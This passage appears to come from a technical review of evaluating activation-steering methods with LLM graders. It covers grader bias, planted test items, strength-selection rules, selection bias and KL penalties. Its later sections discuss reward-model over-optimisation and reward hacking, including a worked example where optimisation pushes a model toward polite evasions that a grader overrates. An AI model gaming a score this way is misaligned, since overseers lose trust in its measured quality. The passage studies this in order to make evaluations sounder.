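Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a grader with CHORD, their measure of distance from human text. Both used Qwen3.5-27B, so any disagreement came from the procedure rather than the choice of model. Both placed human text first, GPT-2 second and a group of experimental models last. Within that group, CHORD placed LangFlow ahead of two similar models, SEDD and MDLM, while the grader put it behind both. The gaps were larger than the variation between batches of text, so chance probably doesn't explain the reversal. A smaller version of CHORD also ranked LangFlow last.

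Changing the grader reliably shifts the level of the scores and can easily reorder methods that score close together, but it seldom changes which methods look badly broken. An evaluator should therefore also grade the last few candidates with a second model from a different family. If the order changes, the evaluator should report a tie until people have rated the answers.

Agreement between two graders is some evidence that their scores are right, but they may share a bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes its two kinds of grader in its subtitle as "Wrong in the Same Places". Agreement between repeated calls to one grader is even weaker evidence. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made the scores more stable, but in most tests they were still less accurate than those of a second trained human rater.

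### Planted test items

An evaluator can detect several of these errors by planting answers with known faults among the real ones. The damaged passages and harmless paraphrases that Liu and colleagues used to test CHORD are a good example. They also had a grader score these texts, and it detected all nine kinds of damage. Its average mark moved by 42.6 times the normal variation between sets of human text for repeated sentences, 28.1 times for shuffled sentences and 9.5 times for reversed causes and effects, compared with 0.3 times for the paraphrases.

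Modern graders can detect the shuffled sentences that GPT-3.5 nearly ignored, at least when every passage is shuffled and the evaluator looks at the average score. They may still miss shuffling in individual answers.

For a steering test, 20 good unsteered answers are enough to start with. The evaluator makes four altered copies of each, plus a paraphrase as a control:

| Planted item | How to make it | Correct result | What a failure would show |
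|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Replace the second half with one phrase, repeated | Fluency falls sharply | The grader overlooks repetition, so its scores favour methods that loop |
| Shuffled sentences | Reorder an answer whose steps depend on each other | Overall sense falls, fluency hardly changes | The grader judges sentences one by one and can't detect a loss of overall sense |
| Fluent off-topic answer | Pair the answer with a different question | Relevance falls, fluency stays the same | If relevance stays high, the grader isn't using the question; if fluency falls, the criteria are bleeding together |
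| Odd but sound answer | Add a harmless remark about the steered concept | Concept expression rises, everything else stays the same | The grader penalises the concept itself, so its scores favour methods that steer weakly |

The evaluator should compare each altered copy with its own original. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, the average over 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 points. Twenty pairs are enough to detect a grader that ignores loops, but detecting a small penalty for the odd remark would take more. With 100 pairs, the margin falls to about 3 points.

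The odd but sound answer needs the most careful writing, because a clumsy remark would deserve a lower score. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should first read these items and remove any that seem awkward. The remaining items can be included in every later grading run, where a sudden change in their scores would also indicate that the provider has updated the grader. In Sunkavalli's study, a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, while detecting the smallest change required about 100 essays.

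## Using a coherence score to choose or train the intervention

Even with a grader that passes those tests, the evaluator has two scores for every setting, one for concept expression and one for coherence. To choose an operating point (the strength and layer at which a method will be used), the evaluator has to combine the scores or put a limit on one. Different rules for doing this can lead to very different settings from the same data.

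### Rules for choosing a strength

Suppose an unsteered model scores 94 for coherence, and an evaluator has measured three steered settings:

| Setting | Concept | Coherence | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Keeps 90% of unsteered coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 20 | 60 | 33 | No |
| Medium | 55 | 60 | 57.5 | 57 | No |
| Weak | 30 | 88 | 59 | 45 | Yes |

The plain average picks the strong setting, the harmonic mean picks the medium one, and the coherence floor leaves only the weak one.

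Robertson and colleagues search for good settings using the plain average of the concept and coherence scores, so that a setting can't score well by ruining the text. But a one-point gain in concept expression fully offsets a one-point loss of coherence. A model that only repeats the concept's name could score 100 for the concept and 0 for coherence, an average of 50. It would then rank above a coherent answer with no trace of the concept, which might score 0 for the concept and 95 for coherence, an average of 47.5.

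The same researchers multiplied the two scores when they compared graders. The product ranks the settings in the table in the same order as the harmonic mean. The researchers measured the graders' agreement on the best setting only for the product, so agreement might be higher or lower under the average.

The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high concept score can't make up for unreadable text. AxBench applies the three-score version to its grades for concept, relevance and fluency:

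score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Each of the three grades is 0, 1 or 2, so an answer can receive only five scores. Three 2s give 2, two 2s and a 1 give 1.5, one 2 and two 1s give 1.2, three 1s give 1, and any 0 gives 0. An answer that only hints at the concept but is otherwise perfect therefore gets 1.5, which is generous if the purpose of steering is to make the concept plain.

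Setting a minimum coherence score avoids having to decide how many points of coherence a point of concept expression is worth. Herbster and colleagues consider only settings that keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence with the good system prompt, and choose the one with the highest trait score. In their compassion test, that baseline was 94, so the minimum was about 85. The unsteered model scored 88 with the cold system prompt, so using that baseline would have lowered the minimum to about 79.

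A floor on the average still allows some terrible answers. If a steered model matches the unsteered model's score of 94 on nine answers out of ten and writes gibberish that scores 0 on the tenth, its average is 0.9 × 94 = 84.6, exactly 90% of the baseline. An evaluator who can't accept that should add a second limit, such as allowing no more than 2% of answers to score below 50.

*Steering Without Breaking* generated 200 texts at each strength from 1 to 20, then picked the strength with the highest concept expression among those that kept perplexity below 100 and graded fluency at or above half its unsteered value. Using two limits is a good idea when the measures miss different problems, but these limits are loose. The fluency scale runs from 1 to 5, and one of the four unsteered models averaged only 2.32, so its limit was 1.16, barely above the lowest possible grade. Another model had an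 unsteered perplexity of 8.6, which could rise more than elevenfold before reaching 100.

The researchers also made an exception for one model, using fluency alone because strong steering produced repetitive text with low perplexity. On two others, they exempted several competing methods from the perplexity limit, arguing that those methods produce high perplexity at any strength. Yet on one of these two models, some of the exempted methods had an average perplexity well below 100. The exemptions kept the methods in the results, but the table now compares settings chosen under different rules.

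Some results don't seem to fit the stated rule. When the researchers steered the model DREAM towards several attributes at once, their three main methods had average fluency scores between 1.34 and 1.69 at the chosen settings. The unsteered model scored 3.75, so the limit should have been about 1.88. Anyone using limits like these should check that the selected settings meet them, and report "no acceptable setting" when none do.

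### Combining the scores answer by answer

An evaluator who uses the harmonic mean should calculate it for each answer and then average the results. Suppose half of a method's answers score 2 for expressing the concept and 0 for readability, and the other half score 0 and 2. Both grades average 1, and the harmonic mean of those averages is also 1, a respectable score. Yet each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, because none achieves the steering's goal of expressing the concept in readable text.

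This can change a published ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, break down the AxBench scores of several methods, including a version of A-PSR, their method of adding a learned vector at every layer. These are two of the results on Gemma-2-2B:

| | A-PSR, likelihood version | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept grade | 0.779 | 0.719 |
| Average relevance grade | 1.700 | 1.760 |
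| Average fluency grade | 1.046 | 1.072 |
| Harmonic mean of the averages | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Reported score, combined per answer | 0.690 | 0.720 |

A-PSR would rank above prompting on the three averages alone, but prompting has the better combined score. Prompting's good grades must have occurred together on the same answers more often.

With the plain average, averaging the two scores for each answer and then averaging over answers gives the same number as first averaging each score over all answers. The rule therefore can't show whether the answers that express the concept are also the coherent ones.

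A simpler alternative is to count successes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.4 million steered answers into three groups. An answer is under-steered if the concept is missing, over-steered if it doesn't coherently address the prompt, and successful if it coherently answers the prompt and includes the concept. They left out prompt and concept pairs whose unsteered answer already counted as a success. Overall success rates were only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector.

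A success rate is easy to understand, and it separates under-steered failures from over-steered ones. An evaluator who sees 60% under-steered and 5% over-steered answers knows to increase the steering strength. However, a barely acceptable answer counts as much as an excellent one, so the rate is little help in choosing between settings that all mostly succeed.

### Comparing methods at a fixed coherence

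To compare two methods fairly, an evaluator can adjust each one until both reach the same coherence and then see which expresses the concept more strongly. Heyman and Vandeputte do this at a coherence of 80 out of 100. They find the right strength by binary search:

1. Start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10.
2. Generate answers at the midpoint, 5, and have the grader score their coherence.
3. If the average is above 80, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
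4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings.

They then interpolate between the concept scores at the measured coherence levels just above and below 80. For example, if the concept score is 70 at a coherence of 82 and 76 at a coherence of 78, the interpolated score at 80 is 73.

The choice of 80 as the coherence level affects how the methods rank. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a plain difference-of-means vector had a concept score of 74.8 at that level, and a trained vector had 70.9. Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the methods at the higher coherence that prompting achieved, where the trained vector led 52.3 to 34.8. An evaluator should therefore report concept scores at two or more coherence levels, or the whole curve of concept expression against coherence.

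Only the second comparison can include prompting, because a prompt has no strength to adjust. The version of A-PSR trained to reproduce a prompted model's activations scored higher than prompting on all three models tested. It scored 83.9 to prompting's 71.6 on Qwen, but led by only about one point on each of the two Llama models. The scores average three traits with 20 questions each, so a one-point lead is too small to show that A-PSR is better on the Llama models.

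Binary search works only if coherence falls steadily as steering strength rises. This seems to hold on average over many concepts. Wu and colleagues found that the relevance grade fell steadily with strength for every method they tested, and Fan and colleagues found that the share of over-steered answers rose steadily. But individual concepts are much less regular. For some, steering goes from too weak to too strong within a small range of strengths.

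Mild steering probably also improves coherence in some cases. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion test, the unsteered model scored 88 for coherence under the cold system prompt, while the best steering method reached about 95, presumably because a kinder answer dealt with the user's question. Suppose an evaluator ran a binary search there for a steering strength that gives a coherence of 90, and the midpoint garbled the text. The search would keep moving towards zero strength, where coherence is 88, and might miss every strength that meets the target.

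The search can fail in other ways too:

- The range may be too small. Fan and colleagues found that one type of vector needed strengths about 20 times as large as another on two of their models. If coherence at a strength of 10 is still above 80, there is no lower point to interpolate from.
- The concept score may peak early. Heyman and Vandeputte report that for some methods, concept expression and coherence both fall once the strength is too high. If the concept score is 90 at a coherence of 88 but only 70 at a coherence of 80, reporting 70 makes the method look worse than it is. The best concept score at a coherence of *at least* 80 is a fairer figure.
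- Noise can send the search the wrong way. If the true coherence is 81 and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, there is a 31% chance of a result below 80. Near the target this does little harm, because the strengths on either side are almost equally good.

The evaluator can catch most of these problems by first measuring coherence at five or six widely spaced strengths and plotting the results. They can then run a binary search within the interval where the curve crosses the target.

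### Why the winning setting looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 equally good settings, measures each with a standard error of 3 points, and chooses the one with the highest score. That setting will be the one whose score was raised most by luck. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen setting's score will be too high by an average of about 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points. With 50 settings, the average error is 6.7 points.

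This selection bias favors methods with more settings to choose from. Selection alone gives a method with 20 settings a 5.6-point advantage over a method with one. The bias is smaller when some settings are clearly better than the rest, because chance then has less effect on which one is chosen. It is also smaller when every setting is tested on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts then raises all the scores together, and only error that differs between settings contributes to the bias.

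Reporting the score on separate prompts, as AxBench does, avoids this bias. The bias could otherwise be large, because AxBench chose among 14 strengths for each concept using only five instructions. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over five has a standard error of 0.22, and the highest-scoring of 14 equally good strengths would score about 0.38 points too high. That is more than the difference-of-means vector's average score of 0.24.

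Fresh prompts remove the bias from the reported score, but they don't improve the choice of steering strength. A strength chosen from five answers will often be wrong, so these AxBench scores probably understate how well the steering methods could do with more careful tuning.

Robertson and colleagues choose the steering intervention and evaluate it on the same questions. Their search runs 50 trials, scores each on 100 questions, and reports the best score. For prompting, they call the score of the best of their five prompts for each concept optimistic because they selected it on the evaluation questions, so they use the average of the five as the main reference. Across their 20 concepts, the best prompt scores 3.3 points more than the average prompt, and for the "apathetic" concept 12.7 points more. Comparing the best of 50 steering trials with the average prompt therefore favours steering,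 though they say they treat prompting as a reference line and not as a competitor.

The final score should also come from a second grader that had no part in the selection, because new prompts don't correct the first grader's consistent mistakes. If the first grader overlooks a fault that appears at one strength, it will overlook the fault on new prompts too, and the search will tend to select that strength. If the second grader gives the winning setting a much smaller lead, the first grader's errors probably helped to select it.

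When several steering strengths score within a standard error of the best, the weakest of them is usually the safest choice. The score can't distinguish them, and weaker steering is less likely to cause damage that the score doesn't measure.

### Cheaper searches

Trying every setting takes a lot of computation. Robertson and colleagues considered nine strengths at every layer, which makes 567 settings on a model with 63 layers. At 100 questions per setting, that is 56,700 answers, and each answer needs two grades.

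The researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next based on the results so far. Their version sorts the settings already tried into a good group and a poor group, estimates where each group lies in the search space, and then tries a setting that resembles the good group and not the poor one. Fifty trials need only 5,000 answers, and the researchers report that this method found good settings more reliably than a grid search with the same budget.

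The researchers shortened the search further by ruling out most layers before generating any steered text. At each layer, they took many differences between activations with and without the concept, measured how closely the directions of these differences agreed at the last token of the prompt, and kept the 15 layers with the best agreement. On average over three models, the search then took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of its best result, and the best result hardly changed.

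The shortcut noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. When the score is a plain average, the search can also come "within 5% of the best" without achieving 95% of the possible improvement. For example, if doing nothing scores 48 and the best setting scores 88, the target is 83.6, which requires only 89% of the possible 40-point improvement.

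Stopping generation early also saves money. Fan and colleagues had the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the unsteered model over the same tokens and compared their activations at several layers. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from the steering. They trained a classifier on these comparisons to predict whether the full answer would be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

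For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.80 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 has a maximum of 1 and gives the three outcomes equal weight, however common each is. Over-steering was the easiest outcome to predict, so the classifier is well suited to discarding settings that are too strong. Fan and colleagues report that using it to guide the search gave nearly the best possible results with a small fraction of the usual computation.

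At 0.72 the classifier still makes many mistakes, so an evaluator should generate and grade full answers at the few strengths that remain. The classifier was also trained on labels from GPT-5-nano, which agreed well with people on 600 sampled answers (a kappa of 0.83), but any errors the labels share will carry over into the search. The three models in the study have at most about 3 billion parameters. The classifier is worth training only for someone who searches often enough that it saves more work than its training takes.

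The theory of steering strength suggests where to start. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for small α, the cross-entropy on ordinary text rises with the square of α. If concept expression grows roughly in proportion to α, the net benefit looks like

benefit = gα − cα²

where g is the gain per unit of strength and c sets the cost. The best strength is g/(2c). With g = 20 and c = 4, that is 2.5, where steering gains 50 points and costs 25. Half that strength keeps half the gain at a quarter of the cost. An evaluator could measure two or three weak settings, fit g and c, and try the predicted optimum first.

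The proof concerns cross-entropy, and a grader's score may follow a different curve. In the recycling answers by Izawa and colleagues, coherence fell by 32.7 points at α = 1 and by 67.6 at α = 1.5. The second drop is 2.1 times the first, close to the 2.25 that a square law predicts. By α = 2 coherence was near zero, so the law no longer applied. Each figure comes from a single answer, so the fit may be a coincidence.

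### Training with a KL penalty

Training a steering vector to raise a coherence score means adjusting several thousand numbers, whereas choosing a steering strength means adjusting only one. Training therefore has far more opportunities to produce text that the score overrates.

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the unsteered model. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari and colleagues look for an intervention that maximises

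E[R] − λ · KL

Here E[R] is the average reward of the steered answers, KL is the divergence between the steered and unsteered models, and λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. R can be any score, including a grader's mark for concept expression, coherence or both.

Which intervention is best depends on λ. The trained vectors had a reward of 9.60 at a KL of 47.5 nats, while the version that penalised the vectors' length had a reward of 8.39 at 0.92 nats. The length penalty therefore lowered reward by 1.21 points and KL by 46.6 nats, or 0.026 points per nat, so the length-penalised version scores better on this objective only if λ is above 0.026. The unpenalised search had a lower reward (9.31) and a higher KL (162.2 nats) than the trained vectors, so it scores worse than they do at any λ, and the penalty used in training them did not reduce reward in this experiment.

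A large λ protects the text's coherence but may leave the steering with no visible effect, while a small λ may let the steering damage the text. The penalty misses the same problems that KL misses when used as a score, so it can't replace a separate coherence check. An evaluator should train with several values of λ and choose among the results using new prompts and a second grader, as when choosing a steering strength.

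### When the score rises and quality falls

The standard experiment on this problem comes from ordinary language-model training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a measure of true quality that they could compute millions of times, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against one of them.

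The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which a program raises a score so far that the quality it was meant to measure gets worse.

One of their two ways of optimising was to generate n answers and keep the one that the imitation scored highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed the curve

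gold score = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 2 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, and by d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain has gone. Larger imitations with more training data could take more optimisation before the gold score fell.

Keeping the best of n answers has a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of 256, which Entesari and colleagues used as a comparison, that is 4.5 nats, far below the 47.5 nats of their trained vectors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers measured the vectors' KL along unsteered answers. Still, the trained vectors were probably optimized harder for the reward model's score than the sampled answers were, so a gain of 0.71 in that score is weaker evidence of better answers than the same gain from sampling would be.

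Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a KL penalty with reinforcement learning, their other way of optimising. The penalty didn't raise the gold score the model reached at a given KL. Its effect was much like stopping training earlier.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) later looked for a better safeguard in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They combined several reward models and set a limit for each score, above which a higher score no longer meant better text. They then trained the model to bring each score up to its limit but no higher. For steering, this would mean training the intervention until its outputs are graded as coherent as the unsteered model's, and ignoring any further rise in the score.

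Another idea is to train against several reward models at once, so that no single model's errors decide the result. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because some errors are common to all the models. Similarly, using several LLM graders wouldn't help with a fault that they all overlook.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

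A KL penalty can fail completely if the score is occasionally wrong by a very large amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treating the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. With heavy-tailed error, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model whose true quality is no better than the original's.

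An example shows how this is possible. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². The original model makes an error above 1,000 once in a million answers. A new model behaves like the original 99% of the time, and for the other 1% it draws only from those rare answers. Its KL divergence is at most

0.01 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.14 nats

and its average reward is about 20 points higher. Now let the new model use answers with errors above a million, which the original writes once in a trillion, and use them 0.5% of the time. The KL limit is still 0.005 × ln(10¹²) = 0.14 nats, but the average reward rises by about 10,000 points. Since at least 99% of the answers are unchanged in both cases, true quality hardly moves.

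This trick isn't worthwhile when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, moving 1% of the answers to errors above t adds about 0.01t to the reward and up to 0.01t nats to the KL, so the gain is about one point per nat however extreme the answers are. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to better answers. They also tested real reward models and found results consistent with light tails.

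The theorem shows that such harmful models exist, but not that training would find one or that a steering vector could produce one. A single vector added to every token could not easily leave 99% of answers unchanged while completely changing the rest.

A grader that scores from 0 to 100 can't make an error larger than 100 points, so its errors are never heavy-tailed and the theorem's worst case can't occur. But the theorem's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply either, because errors on this scale depend on quality. The grader can overrate an answer only by the difference between 100 and the score it deserves, so the largest possible errors in a steered model's favour are on bad answers.

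Suppose an unsteered model gives ordinary answers with a score of 60 in 99.9% of cases, and a polite evasion in the other 0.1%. The grader wrongly gives the evasion 100. If the intervention could produce any mixture of answers, the one that maximises E[R] − λ · KL would multiply each answer's original probability by exp(R/λ) and rescale the total to 1. For three values of λ, the share of evasions would be:

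| λ (points per nat) | Share of evasions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 62 |
| 5 | 75% | 90 |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 100 |

At λ = 5 the KL divergence is only 4.6 nats for the whole answer. When the penalty was halved, the model went from a slight increase in evasions to evading most of the time, and its score from the grader improved greatly. So a bounded score limits how high the average can go but doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

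Some grader-based scores, such as Elo ratings and the log-odds that a grader prefers an answer, have no upper limit. Anyone who trains on such a score should cap it or check how extreme its largest values are.

### Graders in the training data

A grader can also affect training without supplying the reward. Heyman and Vandeputte prompted a model to show a trait, had graders score its answers, and dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence or showed too little of the trait. They then trained their steering methods on the remaining answers, using the trait score to set the steering strength for each example.

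This method puts little optimization pressure on the grader. Keeping a share s of the answers shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of ln(1/s) nats, which is 0.22 nats for a filter that keeps 80% of them. The training doesn't optimize the grader's score either. One version trains the steered model to assign a high probability to the prompted model's answers, and the other trains it to reproduce the prompted model's activations.

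The two versions can differ greatly in coherence while doing equally well at the task. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Gemma-2-9B to follow formatting instructions and used a program to check whether its answers did.

| Steering on Gemma-2-9B | Instructions followed | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 96.6 |
| A-PSR, likelihood version | 71.9% | 82.3 |
| A-PSR, activation version | 71.3% | 95.1 |

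Choosing the training method by the first column alone would favor the likelihood version, gaining 0.6 percentage points but losing 12.8 points of coherence. On three other models, the likelihood version's instruction-following rate was 7 to 20 percentage points higher, and the coherence gap was at most 2.3 points. The best choice depends on the model. All these tests used a strength of 1, so tuning it might narrow the gaps.

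In the persona tests, the coherence grader that filtered the training data also scored the results. If this grader misses a fault, examples of it stay in the training data, and the evaluation also misses it in the steered answers. A-PSR also did well on AxBench, which provides some independent support because it uses a different grader, although one from the same company. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measured a wider set of side effects and found that A-PSR did more harm than prompting, including a larger loss of relevance.

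Training a steering vector directly on a grader's coherence score would put far more optimization pressure on the grader, so a rise in that score would need independent confirmation. To check it, researchers can save the vector at several points during training and use each version to answer new prompts. A grader from another model family scores all the answers, and people compare pairs from an early and a late version without knowing which is which. If the training grader's score keeps rising after the second grader's score levels off, training should have stopped when the second score levelled off. Because the second grader's score then helps to choose the vector, it is no longer independent either, and the final figure should come from the human comparisons.

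Two graders may also use different ranges of the scale, which makes the sizes of their gains hard to compare. The planted items from the previous section can put the gains on a common scale. If removing a repetition loop raises an answer's score by 40 points with the training grader and by 20 with the second grader, a 10-point gain from training should be about 5 points with the second grader. A gain of 1 point would suggest that most of the improvement was specific to the training grader.
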